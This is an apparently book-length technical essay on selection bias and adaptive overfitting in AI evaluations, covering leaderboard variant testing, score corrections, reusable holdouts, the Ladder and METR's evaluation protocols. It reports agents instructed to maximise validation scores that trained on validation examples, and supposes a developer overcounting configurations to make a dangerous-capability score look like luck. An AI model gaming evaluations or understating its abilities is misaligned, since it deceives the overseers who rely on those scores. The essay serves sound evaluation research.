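Selection bias is easiest to calculate when all the configurations are equally good, because the winner's lead is then due entirely to luck.

### Equally good candidates

Suppose k candidates all have the same true success rate p, meaning that each would complete a share p of an endless supply of similar tasks. The evaluator runs each candidate once on n tasks. A single result is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The score is the average of n results, which divides the variance by n. The standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true rate, is therefore

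standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With a few dozen tasks, the scores follow roughly the bell shape of a normal distribution around p. Each score is then about p plus the standard error times a random draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best score is p plus the standard error times the largest of k such draws. If mₖ is the average value of that largest draw, then

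expected excess of the best score = mₖ × √(p(1 − p)/n).

In the invented server evaluation, the starting configuration repaired 40% of 50 machines. With p = 0.4 and n = 50, the standard error is √(0.24/50), or 6.9 percentage points. With 500 machines it would be 2.2 points. If the candidates' scores are independent, the excess is:

| Candidates | Average largest draw (mₖ) | Excess with 50 tasks | Excess with 500 tasks |
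|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.1 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 12.9 points | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 17.4 points | 5.5 points |

If a team tried twenty variations of a configuration with a true success rate of 40%, and none of them changed that rate, its best score on 50 tasks would average about 53%. The server team reported 54%, the best of twenty-one scores, so on these assumptions luck alone could explain nearly all of its gain.

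Most of the inflation comes from the first few candidates. Going from one candidate to ten adds 10.7 points to the score, and the next ninety add fewer than seven. Using more tasks reduces the inflation, but halving it takes four times as many.

Some papers approximate mₖ as √(2 ln k), which is accurate only when k is very large. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that this gives 1.67 for four candidates, when the true value is 1.03. The normal distribution is assumed only for convenience. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best of two or more independent scores from any one distribution is too high on average whenever the scores vary.

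### Scores on shared tasks

The assumption of independent scores is usually wrong, because evaluators run every candidate on the same tasks. If the fifty servers happen to have unusually difficult faults, all the candidates score badly.

Let r be the correlation between two candidates' scores. Each score's error then has a part common to all candidates, with a share r of the variance, and a part of its own, with the remaining 1 − r. The common part raises or lowers every score equally, so it has no influence on which candidate wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the candidates' own parts inflate the best score, and their standard deviation is √(1 − r) times the full standard error. The expected excess becomes

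mₖ × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − r).

For twenty candidates and 50 tasks, the excess falls from 12.9 points to 9.1 if r is 0.5, and to 4.1 if r is 0.9. Small variations on one prompt may well be highly correlated. The error they share remains, however, and can make all twenty scores too high or too low as estimates of performance on other servers.

The simple formula can overestimate the excess on public leaderboards. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, using a copy of the leaderboard with 173 entries. Two entries shared first place with 79.2%. For 173 independent and equally good entries, the formula would put the excess in the top score at about 5 points, but Xu and colleagues estimate 0.9 points. Their estimate is lower because the entries share their tasks and most were too weak to have a realistic chance of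 coming first.

Their estimate comes from a bootstrap, which treats the observed tasks as a stand-in for the wider population of tasks. It draws a smaller set at random from the 500 tasks, with repeats allowed, finds the entry that scores best on that set, and measures how far that entry's score on the set exceeds its score on all 500. The average excess over 5,000 draws, scaled down to allow for the smaller sets, estimates how much selection inflates the winning score. Because each draw includes every entry's results on the same tasks, the method preserves the correlations between entries without requiring an estimate of r.

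To check the correction, Xu and colleagues repeatedly split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, picked the best configuration on one half and scored it again on the other. Its score on the first half was too high by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and off by 0.73 after it. On the full benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the highest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. Even 0.9 points matters at the top of a crowded leaderboard, because seven of the 13 rises in the SWE-bench Verified record during 2025 were smaller than that.

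### Candidates that really differ

Most evaluators revise a configuration because they expect some versions to be better than others. The winner's lead over the average candidate is then partly real. If the candidates' true rates have standard deviation s, and the part of the error that differs between candidates has standard deviation e, the real share of the lead is, on average,

s² / (s² + e²).

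This result is old. Animal breeders use a version of it to predict how much of a prize parent's advantage its offspring will inherit, and Hu and Tang apply it to language models that revise their own instructions.

In the server evaluation with r = 0.5, e is 4.9 points. If the twenty candidates' true rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, their scores have a standard deviation of 7.0 points around their common error, and the winner leads the average candidate by 7.0 × 1.87, or 13.1 points. About 6.7 points of that lead are real and 6.4 are luck, compared with 9.1 points of luck when the candidates were equally good. Real differences make the search more worthwhile and the selection bias smaller, because ability now partly determines which candidate wins. Evaluators can't tell from the scores alone how much of the 13.1-point lead is luck.

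A team can also select on luck when it tests only one new candidate, if it keeps only the changes that raise the score. Suppose a reworded prompt truly lowers the success rate by 6.9 points, and the measured difference between the old and new prompts has a standard error of 6.9 points. The new prompt will still score higher about one time in six. In those cases the measured gain averages 3.6 points, which is more than ten points above the true effect.

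Hu and Tang tested the theory with small Qwen models that wrote four new versions of an instruction in each round and kept the best if it beat the current one. The tasks included classifying questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving mathematics problems. The researchers scored the accepted instructions on 600 further questions to find their true gains. The calculation applies most directly to changes accepted in the first round, before the search had reused any questions. There were 72 of these, and the measured gain exceeded the true gain as follows:

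| Questions used to choose | Average excess found | Average excess predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 64 | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 256 | 0.1 points | 1.3 points |

The averages agree well, but the predictions for individual tasks were much less accurate. With 16 questions, the formula predicted an excess of 7.0 points on bank queries, but the actual excess was 12.9. The formula is therefore a fair guide to how much inflation to expect across many projects, but it should not be relied on to correct a single score.

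### Luck in the runs and fit to the tasks

A winning score can be too high because of run luck or task fit. Run luck changes whenever the team reruns the same configuration on the same tasks, but task fit stays the same. For instance, the advice to check the mail log would suit the same two mail servers on every run.

Suppose that half the variance in the server scores comes from how hard the fifty machines are for every candidate, a third from run luck, and a sixth from each candidate's fit to the tasks. Run luck then has a standard deviation of 4.0 points, close to the 3.6 points across the team's five runs of a single configuration. The correlation r is 0.5, so the best of twenty equally good candidates has an expected excess of 9.1 points. Of this, 6.1 points come from run luck and 3.0 from task fit.

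Rerunning the winner on the same fifty machines and reporting only the new score removes the 6.1 points on average. The 3.0 points remain however many times the team repeats the runs. The team can detect them only by testing the winner on new machines, which is why evaluators keep a held-out set.

Running every candidate several times before choosing reduces the total inflation but increases the part due to task fit. With five runs per task, the variance from run luck falls to a fifth of what it was, and the expected excess falls from 9.1 points to about 6. The part due to task fit rises from 3.0 points to 4.5, because the team now chooses mainly between differences that persist from run to run. Stable scores therefore don't guarantee a good result on new tasks. If an agent behaves identically every time, there is no run luck, and a rerun would reproduce the inflated score exactly.

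Xu and colleagues' bootstrap covers only part of this. They resample tasks but take the published results as given, and they say that variation between fresh runs needs to be assessed separately.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute over choosing among unseen candidates concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores similar to chess ratings, and a model with a 50-point lead over another wins about 57% of their direct comparisons.

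Model providers could test unreleased variants on the site under invented names, see the results, and release whichever they liked. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues set out to count these tests. Several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 comparisons and asked each model who had made it. They identified 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. According to the paper's conference abstract, a provider that had tested 27 variants made one public, and that one took second place.

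The researchers couldn't see the private variants' scores, so they estimated the advantage by running a simulation and submitting models of their own. In the simulation, where variants had an average score of 1200, testing 20 of them raised the expected best score by about 50 points. Two identical copies of one Cohere model they submitted scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

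The platform's operator, now called Arena, rejected the estimates. Responding to a claimed boost of more than 100 points, it said the simulated figures depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. From its own analysis, it estimated an effect of around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards zero as new users voted. It also said that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was ordinary statistical noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped, and that any provider could test as many variants as the site had capacity for.

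Both sides are right about the identical copies. If the published ranges are 95% intervals, the gap between the copies' scores is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it isn't evidence that the models differ. But a provider free to publish the higher score would still gain from the gap, which is what the experiment was meant to show.

The two sides' estimates are also closer than they look. For the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate an excess of 17.7 points, using a standard error of 6.3 points and the approximation √(2 ln k) for the largest of k draws. On average, the largest of 50 draws is actually 2.25 standard errors above the mean, which gives an excess of 14.3 points, closer to Arena's estimate of 11.

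The paper's larger figures come from variants whose true scores differ. If those scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the paper puts the "bias" for the best of 50 at about 56 points, but the accurate average is 47. By the formula for the real share of a lead, about 43 of those 47 points are a true advantage over the average variant, and only 4 are luck. Arena is therefore right that most of such a gain would survive further voting. The paper's complaint about fairness still stands to the extent that some providers didn't know they could test many variants, since they would have missed a real advantage. Even a true advantage on Arena reflects only the preferences of the people who vote there.

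New votes on the released model remove the luck if the site gives them enough weight. If it pooled 2,000 new votes with the 3,000 used to choose the model, a 14-point excess would still be more than 8 points. Scoring the model on the new votes alone would eliminate the excess. After the dispute, Arena promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until it has enough new votes, but doesn't specify how many. Providers are still allowed to test several variants.

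### Correcting a score for the number of candidates

An evaluator who has no new tasks can at least use the number of candidates to judge how impressive the best score is. A useless change has a 5% chance of passing a significance test at the 5% level, but with twenty independent useless changes, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The Bonferroni correction is a familiar way to make the test stricter. It divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the twenty changes has to pass at the 0.25% level.

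Investors have a more developed correction for this problem. A bank can try thousands of trading rules on past prices and advertise the one that would have made the most money. Investors often judge such rules by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of the returns. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposes a correction for the number of rules tried and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution.

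The correction first calculates the Sharpe ratio that the luckiest of N worthless rules would be expected to show:

threshold = s × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))].

Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the rules tried, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal distribution. The constants γ and e are about 0.577 and 2.718. The square bracket approximates mₖ, the average largest draw. For 20 rules it gives 1.90, while the exact value is 1.87. So the threshold is calculated the same way as for the server scores, with returns in place of repaired machines.

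The second step measures how far the best rule's ratio, SR, lies above the threshold, given T periods of returns:

z = (SR − threshold) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²).

Skewness describes how lopsided the returns are, and kurtosis describes how often extreme returns occur. Normally distributed returns have a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z.

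Suppose a firm tries 100 rules on 60 months of normally distributed returns. The monthly Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.13, and the best is 0.35. The result depends heavily on how many rules the firm admits to having tried:

| Rules reported | Threshold | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.33 | 56% |

With the true count, the best rule looks about as good as the luckiest of 100 worthless ones. The 56% is not the probability that the rule works. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists that kind of confusion and failing to adjust for multiple tests among the common mistakes in using the ratio.

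An evaluator can make a similar adjustment. The server team scored 21 candidates. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the expected excess is 9.3 points, and subtracting it would lower the team's 54% to about 45%. If the scores are independent, the corrected figure would be 41%, so the correction depends substantially on a correlation that few teams report. Subtracting the full excess also corrects too much if the candidates really differ. The formula also assumes that the team designed all the candidates in advance, but the server team designed many of its changes after seeing earlier scores.

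### Why an undercount defeats the correction

Small errors in the count change the correction only a little, because the average largest draw grows slowly with the number of candidates. If the server team left out its eight discarded changes and reported 13 candidates, the correction would fall from 9.3 points to 8.2. But if a team scored 100 candidates and mentioned only the winner, its score would get no correction, though it needed one of about 12 points. In the trading example, the same omission made an unremarkable result seem almost certain.

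Readers can't detect the omission from the winning score, and the people who know the true count often benefit from reporting a lower one. Leaving out poor candidates can also make the remaining scores more alike, which lowers s and therefore the threshold. A bootstrap doesn't correct for the omission because it can resample only the reported entries. Xu and colleagues therefore name selective reporting as a bias that their method doesn't cover.

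Singh and colleagues therefore asked Chatbot Arena to publish the score of every variant permanently and to set a public limit on private tests, for example three at a time per provider. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena shares the results of anonymous tests privately with the provider and lists only publicly available models. Readers of the leaderboard still can't tell how many variants a provider tried before the one listed.

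A developer might also overcount configurations when it would prefer a low score, as it might in a test for dangerous abilities. It could add fifty trivial prompt rewordings to its list of configurations, claim a larger correction, and argue that the model's best result was mostly luck. The rewordings' scores would be highly correlated, so they would add little real inflation, but a reader could discover that only from each configuration's score on each task.

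## What changes when each revision depends on earlier test scores

The formulas for selection bias don't cover adaptive reuse, where each new configuration depends on earlier scores on the same tasks, as the server team's advice about the mail log did. Adaptive reuse can inflate a score far more than choosing from a fixed list, because the team can learn from earlier scores what suits these particular tasks and build that into the next configuration.

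### Configurations that could have arisen

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far a score is likely to stray from the true success rate. If a team chooses a configuration without seeing any results from n randomly drawn test tasks, the probability that its score on them is wrong by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). For k configurations on a fixed list, the probability that at least one is that far off is at most k times as large. Setting this limit to 5% and solving for ε gives

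ε = √(ln(2k/0.05) / (2n)).

For 21 configurations and 50 tasks, the margin ε is 26 percentage points.

With adaptive reuse, k has to include every configuration the team might have scored if the results had been different. Suppose the server team learned only whether each revision beat the best score so far, and would always have reacted to the same results in the same way. Its first revision would have been the same in any case, but its second could have taken two forms, depending on how the first one did. The third could have taken four forms, and the twentieth 524,288. Including the starting configuration, 1,048,576 configurations could have arisen, although the team scored only 21. The margin rises to 42 points. If the team saw the exact number of repaired machines each time, each of the 51 possible scores could have led to a different next revision, and the margin would be 91 points,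 which guarantees almost nothing.

These margins allow for any way of reacting to the results, so ordinary revision will usually do much less damage. But *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple procedure that does a lot of damage on a test of yes/no questions. Someone submits many answer sheets filled in at random, notes which ones score above 50%, and combines those by majority vote on each question. With 4,000 questions and 400 random sheets, the combined sheet would score about 57% on average, by a normal approximation, although it would get only half of any new questions right. The best of the 400 original sheets would score about 52%. The procedure therefore gains more from the 401st submission, the only one that depended on earlier scores, than from choosing among the first 400.

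The standard remedy is to use new tasks for every revision, but the server team would have needed 1,050 machines instead of 50. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes methods that need less data. If analysts fix m questions about a dataset in advance, the number of samples they need to answer all of them to within a tolerance τ grows like (log m)/τ². If they choose each question after seeing earlier answers and simply report averages, that number can grow in proportion to m. One of the paper's methods needs about r(log m)/τ² samples, ignoring constants, where r is the number of rounds in which new questions depend on old answers. Scoring ten prompts as a batch and looking at the results once therefore takes far fewer samples than looking after every prompt, even with the same number of candidates.

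### The reusable holdout

In a second paper, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a procedure called Thresholdout. It stands between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst can study the training data freely, as an evaluator can study a development set, but can learn about the held-out data only by submitting a question to the procedure. For an evaluator, the question would be a configuration's success rate. Thresholdout then works as follows:

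1. It calculates the success rate on the development set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the development score. The evaluator learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with noise added, and subtracts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

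The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any individual. Changing one held-out task would barely change the probability of any answer, so the evaluator can't learn enough about individual tasks to fit a configuration to them. The number of held-out tasks needed grows only logarithmically with the number of questions, but much faster with the budget, which limits how often the evaluator can be caught overfitting.

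Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data with 10,000 variables and labels assigned by coin flips, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training and held-out data, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. An ordinary held-out set of 10,000 examples gave an estimated accuracy above 63%. With Thresholdout, the estimate stayed within about 4 percentage points of the true accuracy. When the researchers gave 20 of the variables a weak connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

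Thresholdout is of little use for a small evaluation. The paper's theorem would require more than a million held-out tasks to give answers accurate to within 10 points for twenty configurations, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. The theorem's settings are not meant for direct use, and the experiment used less noise. But two scores from separate sets of 50 tasks typically differ by about 10 points by chance. A 4-point threshold would therefore signal overfitting about two-thirds of the time when there was none, while a 20-point threshold would miss most real cases.

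### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions like those on Kaggle, a website where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 5 points. If a submission beats the team's published best by more than one step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it shows the old best again, so the team never learns how the new submission scored. Applied to the six configurations in the server team's log, the rule gives:

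| No. | What changed | Score | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting configuration | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | Passed on the whole fault description | 46% | 45% |
| 2 | Raised the command limit | 50% | 45% |
| 11 | Added advice about the mail log | 52% | 50% |
| 12 | Asked for a written plan | 48% | 50% |
| 15 | Reworded the prompt | 54% | 50% |

The reworded prompt gets no credit, so the team has no reason to keep it. Raising the command limit also gets no credit when the team first tries it, though it probably helped. With 50 tasks, a rule strict enough to exclude lucky gains will also exclude many real improvements.

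The Ladder works by limiting how many different sequences of published scores a team can see. With 5-point steps, the published score can rise only about twenty times, however many configurations the team submits, so a short list of when it rose and to what value describes everything the team has learned. Blum and Hardt count the possible lists to show that the error in the published best score is at most of the order of (log k/n)^(1/3) after k submissions. The majority-vote procedure can produce an error of the order of √(k/n) on an ordinary leaderboard. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies that error by ten, but raises the upper bound on the Ladder's error by only about a quarter. No method can get the error below the order of √(log k/n), even when the team fixes its submissions in advance.

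The guarantee applies only to the best score so far, so it does not ensure an accurate score for every discarded configuration.

Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that doesn't require the organiser to choose a step size. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds the standard error of the difference between the two submissions, a threshold they describe as a rule of thumb. They used this version to rerun a Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 1,785 real submissions and a public set of 3,600 photographs. The rankings hardly changed, but the original leaderboard had shown little overfitting, so this mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm in an honest competition.

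Anyone with several accounts can get around the limit. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Two engineers who each had a Ladder for the same fifty machines could also get around the limit by sharing their scores.

### A guarantee for one-bit feedback

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, simplify the Ladder further. In their version, whoever is revising learns only whether each submission beat the best so far. The evaluator sets maximum numbers of queries (T) and improvements (K) before the search starts, and the search stops when it reaches either limit.

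The first submission always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. By the j-th improvement, the other j − 1 improvements can have fallen anywhere among the remaining T − 1 queries, so the number of possible histories is at most

Nⱼ = C(T − 1, j − 1),

the number of ways to choose j − 1 items from T − 1. Putting Nⱼ in place of k in Hoeffding's limit gives a margin for the j-th improvement:

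εⱼ = √(ln(2Nⱼ/δⱼ) / (2n)).

Here δⱼ is the share of the allowed 5% error probability assigned to that improvement. Bertran and colleagues use 5,000 validation items, 50 queries and at most seven improvements, with the 5% divided equally. The last column below repeats the calculation for 89 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 2.1:

| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin with 5,000 items | Margin with 89 tasks |
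|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | ±2.4 points | ±17.8 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | ±3.9 points | ±29.5 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | ±4.7 points | ±35.2 points |

Adaptive reuse doubles the margin in both columns, but the difference in the number of tasks multiplies it by more than seven. An evaluator would need about 4,400 tasks to reduce the seventh margin to 5 points.

The 35 points are a worst-case guarantee covering every possible way of responding to the feedback, including deliberate attempts to exploit it, so they aren't an estimate of how much a score is inflated. If a team scored 50 equally good configurations on 89 tasks, with a true success rate of 50% and independent scores, the best score would be about 12 points too high on average. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5, the excess would be about 8 points. Real searches also find real improvements, which reduces the excess further.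 Subtracting 35 points from a score would therefore usually be far too large a correction. But the calculation does show that, with 89 tasks, limiting feedback to one bit can't by itself prove that a 20-point gain is real.

### Searches that did not overfit, and searches that did

Bertran and colleagues also ran experiments in which agents based on Claude Opus developed machine-learning models for eight datasets, including census records, photographs, film reviews and text for training a small language model. The agent, which they call the explorer, could read the training data but not the validation data. It wrote training code, received a validation score and tried again, sometimes several hundred times. The researchers kept a holdout that the explorer never saw. Validation and holdout performance stayed close on all eight datasets.

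They suspected this was because a good strategy takes few words to describe, and a short description can't contain much information about thousands of individual validation examples. To test this, they had another agent summarise the explorer's strategy in at most 32 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result using the summary and the training data, but no validation data. It came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 points where the explorer had set a new best. Without a summary, fresh agents did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries contained useful information.

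On all eight datasets, explorers given one-bit feedback, which told them only whether they had improved, matched or slightly beat the holdout performance of those given full scores. On the five classification datasets, where the researchers could calculate guarantees, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points. The guaranteed margins ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points, based on a formula that gives tighter margins when accuracy is far from 50%.

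The support for short descriptions is mainly experimental. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, the paper's formula gives a 32-token summary a margin of about 20 points. The researchers acknowledge that this limit is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely.

The researchers then tried to make the agents overfit. They told explorers to maximise validation performance, let them open individual validation examples, and for some datasets reduced the validation set or added wrong labels. For one photograph dataset, they cut the validation set from 5,000 images to 200. Of 102 points where an explorer had set a new best, 38 had validation performance more than 10% better than holdout performance. The explorers had trained their models on the validation examples. When fresh agents tried to reproduce the results from 128-token summaries, the false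 gains disappeared. Failure to reproduce identified all 38 overfitted results and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

The researchers changed several conditions at once, so the 38 cases don't show how much overfitting came from access to examples and how much from the instructions or smaller datasets. But every method the explorers used to exploit the validation data required direct access to it. Hundreds of rounds of numerical feedback had produced no comparable gap.

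### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

Human researchers have been reusing test sets for much longer, with surprisingly little overfitting. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs that people used for about a decade to compare image classifiers, often tuning their models on the test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could to gather 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then scored a wide range of existing models on them.

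Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images. The better models tended to lose less. If years of tuning had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one based on an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

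Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. To test this, they made three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying how many paid workers had agreed that an image matched its label. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set for the version with the least agreement, and 2.1 points higher for the version with the most. Small differences in how people choose test items can therefore produce drops that look like overfitting, and an evaluator who writes new held-out tasks faces the same problem.

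The experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that tuning might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Ruling that out requires a second test set drawn from exactly the same source as the first. Kaggle competitions provide one, because the organisers split the test data into one part for the public leaderboard and another for the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two rankings in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Four years earlier, Dwork and colleagues had cited Kaggle as clear evidence of substantial overfitting, referring to particular competitions and to discussions on the site's blog and forums. The larger comparison is better evidence of what usually happens, although overfitting may still have occurred in individual competitions.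 *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), which argues for judging AI systems through competitions, describes its authors as "deeply surprised" by the finding.

Automated tuning has a more mixed record. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed studies in which programs searched for a learning algorithm's best settings, in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. They found no overfitting from the search in about 60% of runs. In the rest, the overfitting was usually mild, according to Bertran and colleagues, but occasionally bad enough that the chosen settings did worse than simple defaults.

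### Few tasks and readable transcripts

Agent evaluations lack some of the conditions that probably protected the older benchmarks, most obviously large test sets. Arora and Zhang (2021) note in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that test sets in machine learning usually contain at least ten thousand items. The standard error of a 50% score is 0.5 percentage points with ten thousand items, 5.3 with 89 tasks, and 7.1 with the server team's 50.

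The number of tasks in a test also affects how people respond to scores. Blum and Hardt suggest that competitions often avoid overfitting because careful analysts unintentionally apply something like the Ladder, acting only on improvements well above their previous best. A two-point improvement is worth acting on when the test has ten thousand items, but on fifty tasks it is only one more repaired machine. The server team kept changes because of gains that small.

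A short description is also less reassuring when there are few tasks. If a final configuration depends on the test results only through ten yes/no answers, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of 3.3 points with 5,000 tasks, but 33 points with 50. In the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, a hint about particular validation examples would have been nearly useless to the fresh agent, which had to turn the summary into a model using only training data. But a hint in an agent's prompt works directly on the task it came from. The server team's advice about the mail log would pass any compression test, however closely it fitted two machines.

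Agent tasks do have one advantage over yes/no questions. The majority-vote procedure is possible because random guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right. Since random commands almost never repair a server, a team that sees only total scores would find it hard to improve them without finding something that works.

Most of that protection disappears when the team reads transcripts. A score out of 50 has 51 possible values, so it carries at most 5.7 bits of information. The server team's 21 scores carry at most 119 bits, about as much as 15 characters of plain text. Reporting pass or fail for each machine would raise the limit to 1,050 bits, or about 130 characters. The transcript of a single failed repair may run to thousands of words, and it can contain the fault description, the error messages, the names of the damaged files and sometimes an almost complete solution. After one reading,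 an engineer or a coding agent could write advice that fits half a dozen machines exactly. The number of times the team looked at results is then a poor measure of how much it learned. The guarantees for Thresholdout and the Ladder also no longer apply, because they hold only if the team receives no information beyond the restricted answers.

Reading transcripts also has benefits that score formulas don't account for. The server team found the truncated fault descriptions this way, and people who understand why a task failed need to rely less on small, noisy score changes. Transcripts therefore make both real repairs and overfitting easier, and which effect is larger depends on how the reviser uses them. The agents that overfitted in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues were instructed to maximise the validation result, and most evaluators don't work that way. But an automated search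 that keeps whichever harness scores highest creates similar pressure to overfit, even without instructions to exploit the tasks.

The historical record is therefore good evidence that people can reuse a large test set many times if they see only scores. It is much weaker evidence about a set of 50 or 89 tasks whose failures the reviser can read. A team can use this difference by reading transcripts from one set of tasks and taking only scores, or only a yes or no, from another, as Ding and colleagues did in their harness searches. The second set loses the protection of score-only access once anyone who is still revising the configuration opens its transcripts, even if the team has scored only one configuration on it.

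## Separating development tasks from held-out tasks

A team can read as many transcripts as it likes from its development tasks if it keeps the held-out tasks away from everyone who revises the configuration. This works only if the team follows the steps in the right order, because each step prevents a different error.

### From the split to the reported score

Suppose the server team starts again with 150 broken machines. Before running the model on any of them, it randomly assigns 70 to development, 30 to validation and 50 to the held-out set, and records the assignments. It revises the configuration using the 70 development machines, reading every transcript. It then runs its five best configurations on the validation machines, looks only at the total scores, and keeps the configuration with the highest score. It freezes that configuration, runs it on the held-out machines and reports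 the result.

The team has to split the machines before the first run. If it ran the model on all 150 machines and divided them afterwards, it would already know which ones the model had failed on and why, and some of its repairs would be based on machines that later ended up in the held-out set. Random assignment stops the team from choosing a convenient division and makes the three sets equally hard on average. If the engineers held out the last 50 machines they built, and had become better at inventing faults by then, a low held-out score could reflect harder faults instead of overfitting.

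A team that skips the revision gets an accurate score for a poor configuration. For example, a scaffold that cuts off fault descriptions during development will also cut them off on the held-out machines.

Skipping validation harms the choice of configuration more than the accuracy of the reported score. The team would pick the configuration with the best development score, which favours a close fit to those 70 machines. The held-out score would still measure that configuration fairly, but another candidate might have repaired more new machines. A team with few tasks may accept this risk, because a small validation set is unreliable for comparing configurations. If two configurations have success rates near 50% that differ by 5 points, and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the worse one will score higher on 30 tasks about 29% of the time.

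Without a freeze, a disappointing held-out score easily leads to another round of revision, which turns the held-out machines into development tasks.

If the team skips the held-out scoring and reports the winning validation score, selection bias will still inflate that score. The inflation averages about 7.5 points for five equally good configurations with a 50% success rate and the same correlation.

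Scoring once on the held-out set means scoring one configuration, which may take several runs. An evaluator following METR's 2024 protocol may need 95% confidence that a model is below a danger threshold. If the confidence interval includes the threshold after one run of each task, the evaluator can rerun all the tasks until the interval falls below it, but the calculation has to correct for stopping at a favourable moment. Unless the corrected interval falls below the threshold, the evaluator has to treat the model as above it. The reruns don't involve any further selection among configurations, because the configuration stays the same.

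### What current guidance asks for

METR's protocol draws the development set from the public part of its task suite and the test set from the non-public part. Evaluators may fix some set-up failures during the test, but not the model's real weaknesses.

METR's elicitation guidelines add a step in which the evaluators explain every failed test run in writing and an outside reviewer compares the explanations with the transcripts. A failure can still count, for example, if that kind of failure never appeared on the development set, if the evaluators tried and failed to fix it there, or if their fix did not carry over to the test set. METR treats a development score well above the test score as a warning of overfitting, especially if the failures on the two sets differ in kind. Ideally, the evaluators would then also test an agent less closely fitted to the development tasks, to see whether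 overfitting had lowered the test score.

METR had not run a full evaluation with this method when it published the guidelines, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". METR also didn't divide the tasks at random. A model is more likely to have seen public tasks in training, so its development score could exceed its test score even if the team's revisions had not overfitted to the development tasks.

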